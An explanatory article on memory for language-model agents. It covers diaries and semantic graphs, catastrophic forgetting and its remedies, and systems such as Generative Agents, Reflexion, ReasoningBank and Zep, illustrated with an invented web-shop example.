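# Cognitive diaries and semantic graphs as memory for language-model agents

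## Why language-model agents forget, and what written memory is for

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running commands, and writing to people. By default, it keeps nothing after a run ends, so developers add written memory that persists between runs. Cognitive diaries and semantic graphs are two kinds. A diary is a dated record that the agent writes of what it did, why, and what it concluded. A semantic graph stores facts as a network in which nodes are things and links are the relations between them. The agent reads both when it starts new work, and developers hope this will make it better at its job without retraining the model. Researchers call this goal continual learning, which means getting better at tasks during use while keeping earlier knowledge and abilities.

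In an invented example, an agent maintains a web shop's software. On 3 March it writes in its diary, "checkout release failed because the payment service needs a version header". On 10 March it adds, "the Orsay team runs the payment service", and on 2 May, "the Lyon team has taken over the payment service". On 5 May the checkout release fails again. If the agent can read these entries, it will probably check the header first and, if that does not help, write to the Lyon team. Without them, it has to work out the header problem again, and it may well write to the Orsay team if an old document still lists that team.

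### Fixed weights and a limited view

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets. The weights don't change in ordinary use, which is why *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes conventional models as static after training. Everything specific to the shop therefore has to reach the model as text. The text a model can read at one time is its context window, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

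When the agent runs into the error on 3 March, the error message joins this text and affects every later step of the session, so the agent does seem to learn within a session. But a session is a single run, and it starts with an empty context window apart from what memory supplies. The harness, meaning the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory, may have saved a complete transcript of the March session to disk. Unless the harness also puts some of that transcript, or notes on it, into the new context window, the model that starts work on 5 May is in the same state as it was on 2 March. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described this problem when it presented a method for long-running coding agents. VentureBeat quoted the company as writing that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

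A bigger context window only postpones the problem. The software engineer Addy Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents* that even a million-token window fills up, and that performance gets worse well before the limit. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), accuracy can drop sharply as the text gets longer or depending on where the relevant passage appears in it. Many harnesses replace older text with a summary to free up space, but whatever the summary leaves out is permanently removed from the model's context.

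### Catastrophic forgetting

An alternative to written memory is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it on records of past events. The long-standing objection is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier abilities because training on something new alters its weights.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave the classic demonstration of catastrophic forgetting, which French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new material, accuracy on the ones sums fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% five rounds later and zero by round 15. Accuracy fell at first even on 2+1 and 1+2, which belong to both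 sets. McCloskey and Cohen tried more hidden units and different learning rates, without satisfactory results. People also forget old lists when they learn new ones, but gradually, as Barnes and Underwood showed in 1959 with pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives.

French attributes the forgetting to the same feature that makes such networks useful, which is that they store everything in one shared set of weights. A model with two weights illustrates the problem. Its output is w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, and both weights start at 0.5. For the input (1, 1) it outputs 1, which we assume is correct. We then train it only on a new example, the input (1, 0) with target 0. Because x₂ is 0, training doesn't change w₂, and the whole correction falls on w₁. With squared error and a learning rate (the factor that scales each correction) of 0.25, each step halves w₁, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and on towards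 0. As the output for the new example approaches its target, the output for (1, 1) falls from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.625, and on towards 0.5.

The weights (0, 1) would give the right output for both inputs. The model can therefore learn both examples, but the new one gives no information about w₂. A large language model has billions of weights and presumably many settings that would suit both old and new tasks, but training on new data alone gives no signal favouring those settings over the others.

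This reflects the stability–plasticity trade-off, the problem of learning new things without losing what was learned before. Frozen weights keep what training stored in them but can't store anything new. If training can change the weights freely, the model learns quickly but loses what they held before.

### Remedies inside the weights

Replay mixes old examples into the new training. In the two-weight model, suppose that every step also includes the old input (1, 1) with target 1. As soon as w₁ drops, the output for that input falls below 1, the correction raises w₂, and the weights settle at (0, 1). This works well when the developer has the old data. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* that developers rarely have it for modern language models, because the models' makers keep the original training data partly or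 wholly private. Replay also becomes more demanding as training accumulates. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) note in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the more data a model has learned from, the more it has to replay.

A different approach penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, estimates each weight's importance and penalises changes to the important ones more heavily. In the two-weight model, the old answer depends equally on both weights, so the penalty resists change in both. If the penalty counts as much as the new error, w₁ settles at 0.25. The new answer is then 0.25 where it should be 0, and the old one is 0.75 where it should be 1. A penalty on each weight separately can only produce this kind of compromise, because it does nothing to raise w₂.

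Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small add-on module. The most common form is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. Removing the module restores the original model, but while the module is active, the output depends on the sum of the frozen and added weights, which can drift just as w₁ did.

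### How much fine-tuned models forget

Prashant and colleagues measured the damage in Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights. They trained it on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so the material could not have been in its earlier training data. They then tested it on other questions about the same authors and on four general tests, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

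| Training method | Accuracy on invented authors (%) | Change on MMLU (points) | Average change on four general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −19.6 | −9.6 |
| Penalty for leaving the original weights | 83.5 | −14.3 | −5.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −9.2 | −7.4 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8 | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| Loss-adaptive learning rate (FINCH) | 83.3 | −0.8 | +0.1 |

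A drop of almost 20 points in general knowledge is too much for learning about 200 authors, and the penalty and LoRA only reduce it. The bottom row shows FINCH, the team's own method. They prove an upper bound on the forgetting that one training step can cause, whose leading term is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss (the model's error on the examples at hand). FINCH therefore takes small steps while the loss is large and longer ones as it shrinks. With a second model, Llama-3-8B, it cut the average drop on the general tests from 9.0 points to 1.2. Ordinary fine-tuning had affected that model differently, lowering its MMLU score by only 3.6 points but its score on a test of following instructions by 21.7.

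Lin and colleagues tested a case closer to an agent's situation. They trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, using batches that each contained only paraphrases of one fact. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a set of general questions it was not being trained on, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with the team's own method. That method requires a model with built-in memory slots and trains only a few hundred of them, chosen because the new fact activates them much more than ordinary text does.

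The training material also affects how much a model forgets. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on a dozen datasets. Training the model to sort voice commands into seven kinds lowered its average score on 15 general tests from 63.3 to 46.2. Training it instead on DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions that require reasoning with numbers, left the average almost unchanged at 63.1. The team then recovered much of the lost performance with a corrective network about 0.13% of the model's size. This recovery is only weak evidence that fine-tuning had made old abilities harder to reach rather than erasing them, because the team trained such networks on labelled examples of general tasks, and some of the repaired scores are well above the original model's.

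By contrast, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found mostly low to moderate forgetting when they surveyed training as companies and laboratories actually do it. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, they compared models before and after almost 30 training runs of common kinds and counted the individual questions that went from right to wrong, correcting for lucky guesses. There was far less forgetting than the literature on continual learning had led them to expect, and larger models tended to forget less.

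The two sets of results are probably compatible, because commercial pipelines train on large and varied collections, whereas the web-shop agent would train on one sentence about a header. Lin and colleagues identify small data from a narrow domain, which is the agent's situation, as the case where repeated updates are most likely to damage general abilities. But FINCH and the sparse method show that much of the damage is avoidable, so catastrophic forgetting alone is not a conclusive argument for written memory.

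Text is also easier to trace and correct than weights. As *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out, once training has spread an experience over the weights, it is hard to locate, trace to its source, or delete. When Lyon takes over from Orsay, the agent can add a line to its diary and mark the old link in its graph as ended. Making the same correction in the weights takes another round of optimisation, and even a successful edit of one fact can harm unrelated abilities. Written stores can still suffer from functional forgetting, in which a note remains but the agent no longer finds or uses it.

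### Two stores, after the brain

Many designs keep one store for particular episodes and another for general knowledge, a division modeled on a theory from neuroscience. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems to explain why people do not forget the way McCloskey and Cohen's network did. According to the theory, the brain has two learning systems that work at different speeds. The hippocampus records individual experiences quickly. The neocortex learns slowly as the hippocampus replays those experiences to it many times, mixed with older material, so general knowledge can build up without new episodes overwriting it. In the two-weight model, a hippocampus would keep the example (1, 1) available for replay.

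French reports an experiment with rats that suggests the value of mixing lessons. Some rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had learned the 8-second one, as though they had forgotten it completely. Rats that had learned both intervals during the same period could switch between them quickly. According to French, a simple neural network would behave in almost exactly the same way.

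An agent's diary is like the hippocampus and its graph is like the cortex, but the graph stores knowledge differently from the cortex. In the cortex, replay slowly adjusts the connections between neurons, producing knowledge that a person can use without looking anything up. An agent's graph is text outside the network. The agent can add a fact to it in a single write, but the fact has no effect until it is loaded back into the context window. If any part of the agent resembles the cortex, it is the model's weights, and replay does not adjust them.

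Neural network researchers used to place lookup tables at the opposite extreme from their own systems, because a table keeps its old entries intact when new ones arrive but cannot generalise from them. A diary or a graph is much closer to a lookup table than to a cortex. Adding a line about Lyon does not damage the line about the header, but the model has to work out anything that follows from the two together each time it reads them.

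### Events, facts and procedures

The vocabulary of agent memory comes from psychology. In 1972, Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, for events, from semantic memory, for facts. A framework called Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents popularized the distinction in agent research. AI Engineer's *Agent Memory* explains that the framework uses it to separate an agent's interaction history from its knowledge about the world or itself. Many authors add procedural memory, for ways of doing things.

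One incident at the web shop can give the agent an event, a fact and a procedure to remember. The event is that the checkout release failed on 3 March. The fact is that the payment service needs a version header. The procedure is to make sure the header is there before a release that calls the payment service. On 5 May the procedure is the most directly useful of the three, but the event is still worth keeping because it is the agent's only evidence for the other two.

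*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns against confusing these kinds of content with the places where they are stored. The same fact can be in a prompt, a database or the weights, and its location affects how likely it is to persist.

*Action is the primary key* (2024) proposes a fairly mechanical way to turn records of events into general knowledge. It describes "cognitive-logs" of two kinds: e-logs, which record single episodes, and s-logs, which record general scenarios. To make an s-log, the system extracts the relevant part of an e-log, replaces the named participants with classes, and replaces the dates with the order of events. The entry of 3 March would then become something like "a release calls a service that needs a version header, the header is missing, the release fails". This step is easy to perform, but it can easily generalize wrongly because a single failure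 gives little evidence about which of its details matter.

### The diary and the graph

A transcript automatically records everything in a session, including every command and error message, while a diary holds only the notes the agent chose to write, so it is short enough to reread. The diary is also the agent's own account of its reasons, which may not match what actually produced its behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes thought logging, in which an outside system examines an AI's workings and lists its goals and judgements over time. For instance, the log might show that the AI judges with 80% confidence that a certain chess move will win. A thought log would not depend on the agent's own testimony, but building one remains a research challenge, whereas any agent that can write to a file can keep a diary.

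The graph breaks notes like these into small statements. For the web shop it might hold the following links:

- payment service → needs → version header
- Orsay team → runs → payment service (10 March to 2 May)
- Lyon team → runs → payment service (from 2 May)

The developer Fareed Khan's tutorial *Episodic + Semantic Memory* shows how an assistant can use two stores together. The assistant keeps past conversations in one store and looks for similar ones when a new request arrives. It keeps facts in a graph, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and looks them up by the names in the request. After answering, it extracts any new facts for the graph and saves the conversation.

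"Semantic graph" is a fairly settled term, but "cognitive diary" has no standard definition in work on AI agents. The cognitive-logs in *Action is the primary key* are about the nearest research term. Some practitioners do use plain "diary". In *Why I Make My Agents Keep Diaries*, the developer who writes as gogogolems values diaries as something for people to read. They quickly show which decisions the model made, where it went round in circles and what it struggled with, so readers don't have to work out from the code changes what it was trying to do.

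The graph has a longer history in computing than the diary. In the 1960s Ross Quillian wrote a program that stored word meanings as a network of linked concepts and compared two words by searching outwards from both until the paths met. In 1975 Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus developed this into a theory of human memory, in which activation spreads from a concept along its links and weakens as it goes, so closely connected ideas come to mind first. Written memory for language-model agents took shape in 2023, once models were good enough to use their own notes. Generative Agents, a simulation of a small town, recorded each character's observations, and the model occasionally drew more general reflections from them. Reflexion had an agent write down why an attempt had failed and read this before the next attempt. MemGPT moved information between the context window and a larger archive. These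 systems relied mainly on passages of text, while later ones such as Mem0 also used explicit networks of facts. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes one version that extracts and consolidates the important points of a conversation and another that also stores the relations between them as a graph.

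## How an agent keeps a diary of its reasoning

In most designs for an agent's diary, the agent acts, receives feedback, writes an entry, and stores it. Before a later task, the harness or the agent selects some stored entries and places them in the context window. The designs differ mainly in where the feedback comes from, how much of the experience an entry includes, and how the selection works.

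### One turn of the cycle

On 3 March the web-shop agent starts the checkout release, and the feedback is an error from the payment service. Feedback can also come from a failed test, a complaint from a colleague, or a second language model that reads the transcript and judges whether the task succeeded. If the feedback wrongly indicates success, the agent writes a confident but false lesson, and later sessions read it.

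The agent can write the entry while it works, using a command that saves text to a file, or the harness can prompt it for one when the task ends. Writing during the work captures details while they are still in the context window, but before it is clear which of them will matter. Waiting until the end lets the agent take the outcome into account, though some details may be lost by then. The harness stores the entry with its date and often with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Software can then find similar texts by comparing their embeddings.

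On 5 May the harness has to decide which entries to load. It can load all of them if there are only three, but with thousands it has to choose, and it can easily choose too early. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked six entries before it received the puzzle. The model got the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available.

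Finally, the selected entries enter the context window, either in the standing instructions at the top or as the output of a command that reads a file. From then on they are ordinary text, which the model may follow, misread or ignore.

### What a useful entry contains

The entry "checkout release failed because the payment service needs a version header" gives an outcome and a cause. It leaves out what the agent did about the problem and how it knew that the header was to blame. A fuller version might look like this:

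| Part | Entry for 3 March |
|---|---|
| Situation | Checkout release, the first since the payment service changed |
| Action | Ran the usual release script |
| Outcome | The payment service rejected every call and the release failed |
| Suspected cause | The calls had no version header |
| Rule | Before any release that calls the payment service, make sure the calls carry the header |
| How the agent checked the rule | In the test environment, calls succeeded with the header and failed again without it |

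The check is probably the most valuable part on 5 May. The agent knows from it that the missing header caused the March failure, so if the header is present this time, the agent can look elsewhere at once. Without the check, the cause might be a guess the agent made just before a retry happened to work. The situation also matters because it shows when the rule applies.

The developer gogogolems uses a longer template for coding agents. It has fields for what the agent did and why, what worked, what didn't, what it learned, and what should happen next. It also includes the user's prompt word for word, the agent's interpretation of it, and advice to a human reviewer on where to look. The developer is sceptical of the field for what deserves a second pair of eyes, because it may add complexity to designs instead of flagging real concerns.

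In one of these diaries, an agent records that it started two jobs at once on a serial device that only one program should use at a time. It stopped both and added a rule to AGENTS.md, the project's file of standing instructions for agents, so that other agents could learn the rule without finding the diary entry. In another diary, an agent checked a colleague's notes against the software's source code and found that a setting recommended in the notes did not exist in the installed version.

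### Choosing entries by score

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, introduced the best-known method of selection. Their town had 25 characters, all run by the model behind the ChatGPT of the time. For each character the program keeps a memory stream, a dated list of observations in plain sentences, such as "the refrigerator is empty". When the character has to act, the program scores every entry in the list:

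score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of in-game hours since the program last retrieved the entry. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the program stores the entry. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of 1 and a break-up as an example of 10. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the current situation, a measure of how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The program rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the entries becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds the three, with every weight α set to 1, and gives the model as many of the highest-scoring entries as fit in the prompt.

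Suppose the web-shop harness uses this formula on 5 May, with the failed release as the current situation, and counts real hours instead of game hours. The agent wrote the three entries 63, 56 and 3 days earlier, and nothing has retrieved them since. The importance and similarity values are invented. Each arrow points from a raw value to its rescaled value.

| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
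|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version header (3 March) | 0.0005 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.80 → 1 | 2.00 |
| Orsay team (10 March) | 0.0012 → 0.001 | 4 → 0 | 0.40 → 0 | 0.00 |
| Lyon team (2 May) | 0.697 → 1 | 5 → 0.25 | 0.44 → 0.10 | 1.35 |

If there is room for two entries, the model gets the ones the task requires, the header and the Lyon team. But recency contributes nothing to the header entry's selection. A decay factor of 0.995 per hour halves the recency score about every six days. That suits a two-day simulation, but in a job lasting months, anything older than a few weeks has a recency score of practically zero.

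The recency clock also restarts whenever the program retrieves an entry, and the formula doesn't measure whether the entry is still true. Suppose the agent read the Orsay entry on 4 May while working on something else, and on 5 May it asks who runs the payment service. If the similarities are 0.90 for Orsay, 0.85 for Lyon and 0.50 for the header, Orsay scores 2.00 and Lyon 1.91, so the outdated entry comes first. If the agent had not read the Orsay entry on 4 May, Lyon would have led by about 2.1 to 1.0.

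The model writes reflections whenever the importance scores of recent observations add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. It reads the character's 100 latest entries and proposes three questions about them. The program retrieves entries that bear on each question, and the model draws conclusions from them, citing by number the entries it relied on. The conclusions go back into the memory stream with pointers to their evidence, so later reflections can build on earlier ones.

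To test the design, the team interviewed the characters after two game days. One hundred people watched a replay of a character's life and ranked answers from five sources by how believable they were. The team converted the rankings into chess-style ratings. The full system scored 29.9. Without reflections it scored 26.9, and without reflections or plans it scored 25.6. Crowdworkers who had studied the character and answered in its place scored 23.0, and the same language model with no memory scored 21.2.

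The test measured whether answers were believable, not whether they were correct or whether the characters got better at anything. Retrieval sometimes returned only part of what a character needed. One character, Tom, remembered that he planned to discuss the election at a Valentine's Day party but was unsure whether there was a party. Other characters embellished what they remembered. One correctly recalled that a neighbour was running for mayor but added an announcement that nobody had mentioned.

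The scoring scheme has lasted nonetheless. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most memory systems that work by retrieval still use it.

### A diagnosis after each failure

An observation such as "the release failed" records what happened, but the agent still has to work out what to do differently. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the agent does this straight after the failure. The harness first prompts the language model to attempt the task. An evaluator, which may be a simple rule, a set of tests or another call to a model, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. If it failed, the harness gives the model the transcript and the verdict and prompts it to write a diagnosis. The harness adds the diagnosis to the context window, and the agent tries the same task again.

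One task in ALFWorld, a collection of text-based household games, required the agent to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug from desk 1, walked to another desk, and tried and failed to switch on a lamp there. It wrote in its diagnosis that it should have looked for the lamp first, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it would go there next time. It succeeded on the second attempt.

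The Reflexion agent solved 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that retried without writing diagnoses stopped improving after six or seven rounds, and the team reports a gain of 22 percentage points from Reflexion. However, each retry was of the same task, so a diagnosis could contain part of the solution, such as where the lamp was. The web-shop agent has a harder problem, because its diagnosis of the 3 March release has to help with a different release on 5 May.

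Shinn and colleagues also tested whether the diagnosis adds anything to the plain transcript. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, agents that had written a diagnosis scored 8 points higher than agents that only reread their latest attempt. The harness compared each answer with the correct one between attempts, so these agents had feedback that an agent in real use seldom gets.

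Feedback was less reliable in the programming experiments, where the agent wrote its own tests for each program and used them to decide whether to revise it. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, the score fell from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's tests. Of the programs that passed these tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, and the agent submitted those wrong programs without revising them further.

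They then removed parts of the system on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Version | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60 |
| Own tests, no diagnosis | 60 |
| Diagnosis, no tests | 52 |
| Both | 68 |

Without tests, an agent that diagnosed its errors did worse than one with no memory at all, because it could not tell when a program was already correct and went on to damage it. Reflexion made no difference to starchat-beta, a weaker model, which solved 26% of HumanEval either way. On WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a requested product, the team stopped after four rounds without progress and found the diagnoses unhelpful. The models are long out of date, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about current agents, but the dependence on good feedback is more likely to still hold.

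Reflexion usually keeps only one to three entries, partly because context windows were short in 2023. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an implementation that still holds at most three and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. Under that limit, a fourth entry in the web shop's diary would replace the one about the header.

### Lessons for different tasks

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory of lessons meant to help with new tasks. After each task, a language model reads the transcript and judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. It then extracts strategies that worked from successes and pitfalls to avoid from failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a longer body with the reasoning behind it, and leaves out low-level details of the original task. A lesson from 3 March might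 be titled "Check what a service requires before changing the release script". When a new task arrives, the harness finds the most similar past tasks by comparing embeddings and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

The main test was WebArena, in which agents do tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The agents started with an empty memory and attempted the tasks one after another. Ouyang and colleagues compared their method with Synapse, which stores raw transcripts, and with Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which stores routines taken from successful attempts.

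| Tasks completed (%) | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank | ReasoningBank, five attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 |

Raw transcripts helped by less than two points, while the distilled lessons added between 4.6 and 8.3. The agents also needed fewer steps, for example 8.3 on average instead of 9.7 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The form of the notes therefore seems to matter, not just their existence. The comparison with AWM is harder to interpret because ReasoningBank stores more general advice and, unlike AWM, also uses failures.

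For the last column, the agent attempted each task five times, and a model compared the attempts before writing lessons. A strategy that recurs across the good attempts is more likely to be sound than one that appears in a single lucky run. Only one attempt per task counts toward the score, but the method uses several times as much computing.

Like Reflexion, ReasoningBank is vulnerable to bad feedback, since a wrong verdict from the judge produces a wrong lesson. It also adds lessons without ever merging or deleting any, so the bank will eventually contain duplicates and contradictions. Ouyang and colleagues kept this part simple to isolate the effect of the lessons themselves.

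### Editing the list item by item

Having the model rewrite all of its notes after every task keeps them tidy but loses details, because each rewrite summarizes the last one. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) documented an extreme case, which they call context collapse. An agent with 18,282 tokens of notes reached an accuracy of 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the notes as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached with no notes.

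Their system keeps the notes as a list of separate items and never rewrites the whole list. Each item has an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or done harm. After a task, the system prompts the model first to say what the attempt teaches, then to express this as small changes to the list. Ordinary code applies those changes and leaves every other item exactly as it was. In the web shop, the news about Lyon would change the item on who runs the payment service but not the header rule. A full rewrite might shorten both to "the payment service has changed recently", which is true but wouldn't help the agent.

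Zhang, Hu and colleagues report average gains over competing methods of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks. The system could learn without correct answers when running the agent's code clearly showed success or failure. Without correct answers or a clear result from the code, the system's notes could make the agent worse, much as happened to Reflexion without its tests.

### What to write down

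None of these designs specifies which events the agent should record. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. In one of the company's experiments, models played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder in which they could keep notes. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026) describes the experiment in detail. The badges a player wins show their progress in the game.

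After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one badge and 413 files in 225 folders. It had made a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. These records kept going out of date as the state of the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its effort on its memory files. Around this point it began its fourth "main" memory folder. In the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine, and did not move in the game.

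Claude Fable 5 had four badges at the same stage and kept nine files in two folders, plus an index. The index held its current goals, plans for coming fights, and its own rules for using the notes. One folder held routes and the other held strategies it had worked out. It didn't record its money or its position, which the screen shows at every turn.

In one of its notes, written after seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, normally one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, the model said it should change the timing of its button presses after three or more failures. It added that it had caught the Magikarp immediately after doing so. The note usefully records a situation, an action, a rule and some evidence, but the evidence is a single success, which could easily be luck.

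Fable 5 is more than a year newer than Sonnet 3.7 and presumably better at planning and at reading the screen, so its notes can't account for all the extra badges. A cleaner test would give Fable 5's notes to Sonnet 3.7, or make Fable 5 record everything. qingze's *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased* summarises an earlier comparison by Anthropic that has the same problem. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files and was stuck in the second town, while Opus 4.6 had ten files and three badges. The 17 wasted steps are better evidence, because the model was visibly maintaining its notes instead of playing.

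Another Anthropic experiment varied the instructions while keeping the model the same. The agent answered a series of questions from a database, learned the correct answer after each one, and could then write a note for later sessions. 机器之心 reports that Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of notes when instructed to record only failures. They did better when simply told that a memory folder was available. The older Sonnet 4.6 needed detailed guidance. Its score almost doubled when it was told to read its notes first and to test its guesses about why it had been wrong.

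The notes also differed between models. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 kept a single reference document and marked which facts it had checked. Opus 5 usually wrote down a rule along with the evidence for it, which most short diary entries leave out.

Lorica advises agents to store what is hard to rediscover, such as verified fixes, rather than conversation histories. By that standard, the header rule clearly belongs in the web shop's diary. The entries about Orsay and Lyon are more doubtful. If the company keeps a current directory of who runs what, the agent would do better to note where the directory is, because its own copy can go out of date.

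### Memory folders in current products

Commercial products mostly give the agent a folder of text files and let the model decide what to write in them. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude view, create, edit, rename and delete files in one directory. Claude issues the commands and the developer's software carries them out, so the developer chooses where the files are stored. The tool automatically adds an instruction for Claude to check the directory before doing anything else, and to save its progress because its context window might be reset at any moment.

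For software projects that run over many sessions, Anthropic recommends a more deliberate routine. In the first session, the agent creates a progress log and a list of features to build. In every later session, it starts by reading these files and ends by updating the log, and it marks a feature as complete only after testing it from end to end. Anthropic also suggests limiting the size of files and deleting those the agent hasn't opened for a long time. Deleting them could remove rules about rare failures that the agent will still need. The web-shop agent, for example, needed its note on the header after two months without a reason to open it.

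At the start of a session, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automatically loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory file, MEMORY.md, into the context window. This part serves as an index to more detailed files. According to 机器之心, there are good reasons to keep it short. Every line uses tokens, a wrong note at the top gets into every session, and Claude Code's documentation warns that the model follows long instruction files less closely. If the line about the Lyon team were the 300th in the file, the model would have to open the file to see it.

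Giving an agent a memory folder also doesn't guarantee that it will write anything. In gogogolems' experience, Claude Code tends to stop keeping its diary as a session goes on, especially after the harness has replaced older text with a summary, so the developer uses a script to repeat the instruction. Claude Code's automatic memory is on by default, but *Auto memory on 21 projects* (rulestack, 2026) reports that 17 of the 21 memory folders were empty. Each project has its own folder, and agents in three of the projects had independently worked out the same fix.

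## How notes are turned into a semantic graph

To turn a diary into a graph, software has to break the diary's sentences into separate facts and connect each fact to those from other entries. A language model does most of this work, guided by a fixed series of prompts. The process is well documented for Zep, a commercial memory service built on the open-source graph engine Graphiti, because its developers published many of the prompts. The paper *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps, which the web shop's entries can illustrate.

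### From three entries to four links

Zep first saves the entry, unchanged and dated, as an "episode". It then prompts the model to list the entities, or things, that the entry mentions, and supplies the four previous messages so that the model can tell what a word like "it" refers to. The model should extract the checkout release, the payment service and the version header from the entry of 3 March. The prompt excludes actions and dates, so "failed" does not become a node. The model then checks its list for entities it missed or made up.

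On 10 March the agent mentions the payment service again, and the graph should still have only one node for it. Zep searches for existing nodes that might match each new entity by comparing name embeddings and looking for shared words in names and summaries. The model then uses the entry to determine whether any of these candidates is the same entity. If the agent had written "payments backend", a word search might miss the match, but the embeddings would probably be close enough to find it.

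Next, the model extracts facts, each relating two different entities. A fact has a short label, such as RUNS, and a fuller sentence with the details. To avoid duplicates, Zep compares each new fact with existing facts that connect the same two entities. The model also works out the dates, turning phrases like "two weeks ago" into calendar dates by counting back from the date of the entry. Zep stores pointers in both directions between each fact and its episode.

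After 2 May the graph might contain these links:

- checkout release → failed for lack of → version header (on 3 March; source: entry of 3 March)
- payment service → needs → version header (from 3 March; source: entry of 3 March)
- Orsay team → runs → payment service (10 March to 2 May; source: entry of 10 March)
- Lyon team → runs → payment service (from 2 May; source: entry of 2 May)

Some of the start dates are probably too late. Zep prompts the model to date a present-tense statement from the day it was written, so the Orsay link starts on 10 March even though the team presumably ran the service before then. The pointers let a reader check a fact against its source, but Zep's *Context Graph overview* warns that they don't guarantee either is correct.

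### When a fact held, and when the system learned it

Zep keeps two timelines, one for when a fact held in the world and one for when the system learned about it. Each link therefore has room for four timestamps:

| Link | Held from | Held until | Added to the graph | Marked as ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orsay team runs payment service | 10 March | 2 May | 10 March | 2 May |
| Lyon team runs payment service | 2 May | – | 2 May | – |

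When the Lyon link arrives, the model checks it against related links for contradictions. If it judges that the two teams can't both be running the service, Zep sets the end time of the Orsay link to the start time of the Lyon link and keeps the old link in the graph. This step relies on careful extraction, because the words "has taken over" make it clear that Orsay has stopped. If the extracted fact is only "the Lyon team runs the payment service", the model could reasonably conclude that the teams share the job and leave both links open.

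The two timelines match here because the agent learned of the handover on the day it happened. If the entry of 2 May had instead said that Lyon took over on 28 April, the Orsay link would end and the Lyon link would start on 28 April, but Zep would still record 2 May as the day it added the change. The graph would then show both that Lyon was running the service on 30 April and that an agent consulting the graph that day would have found Orsay.

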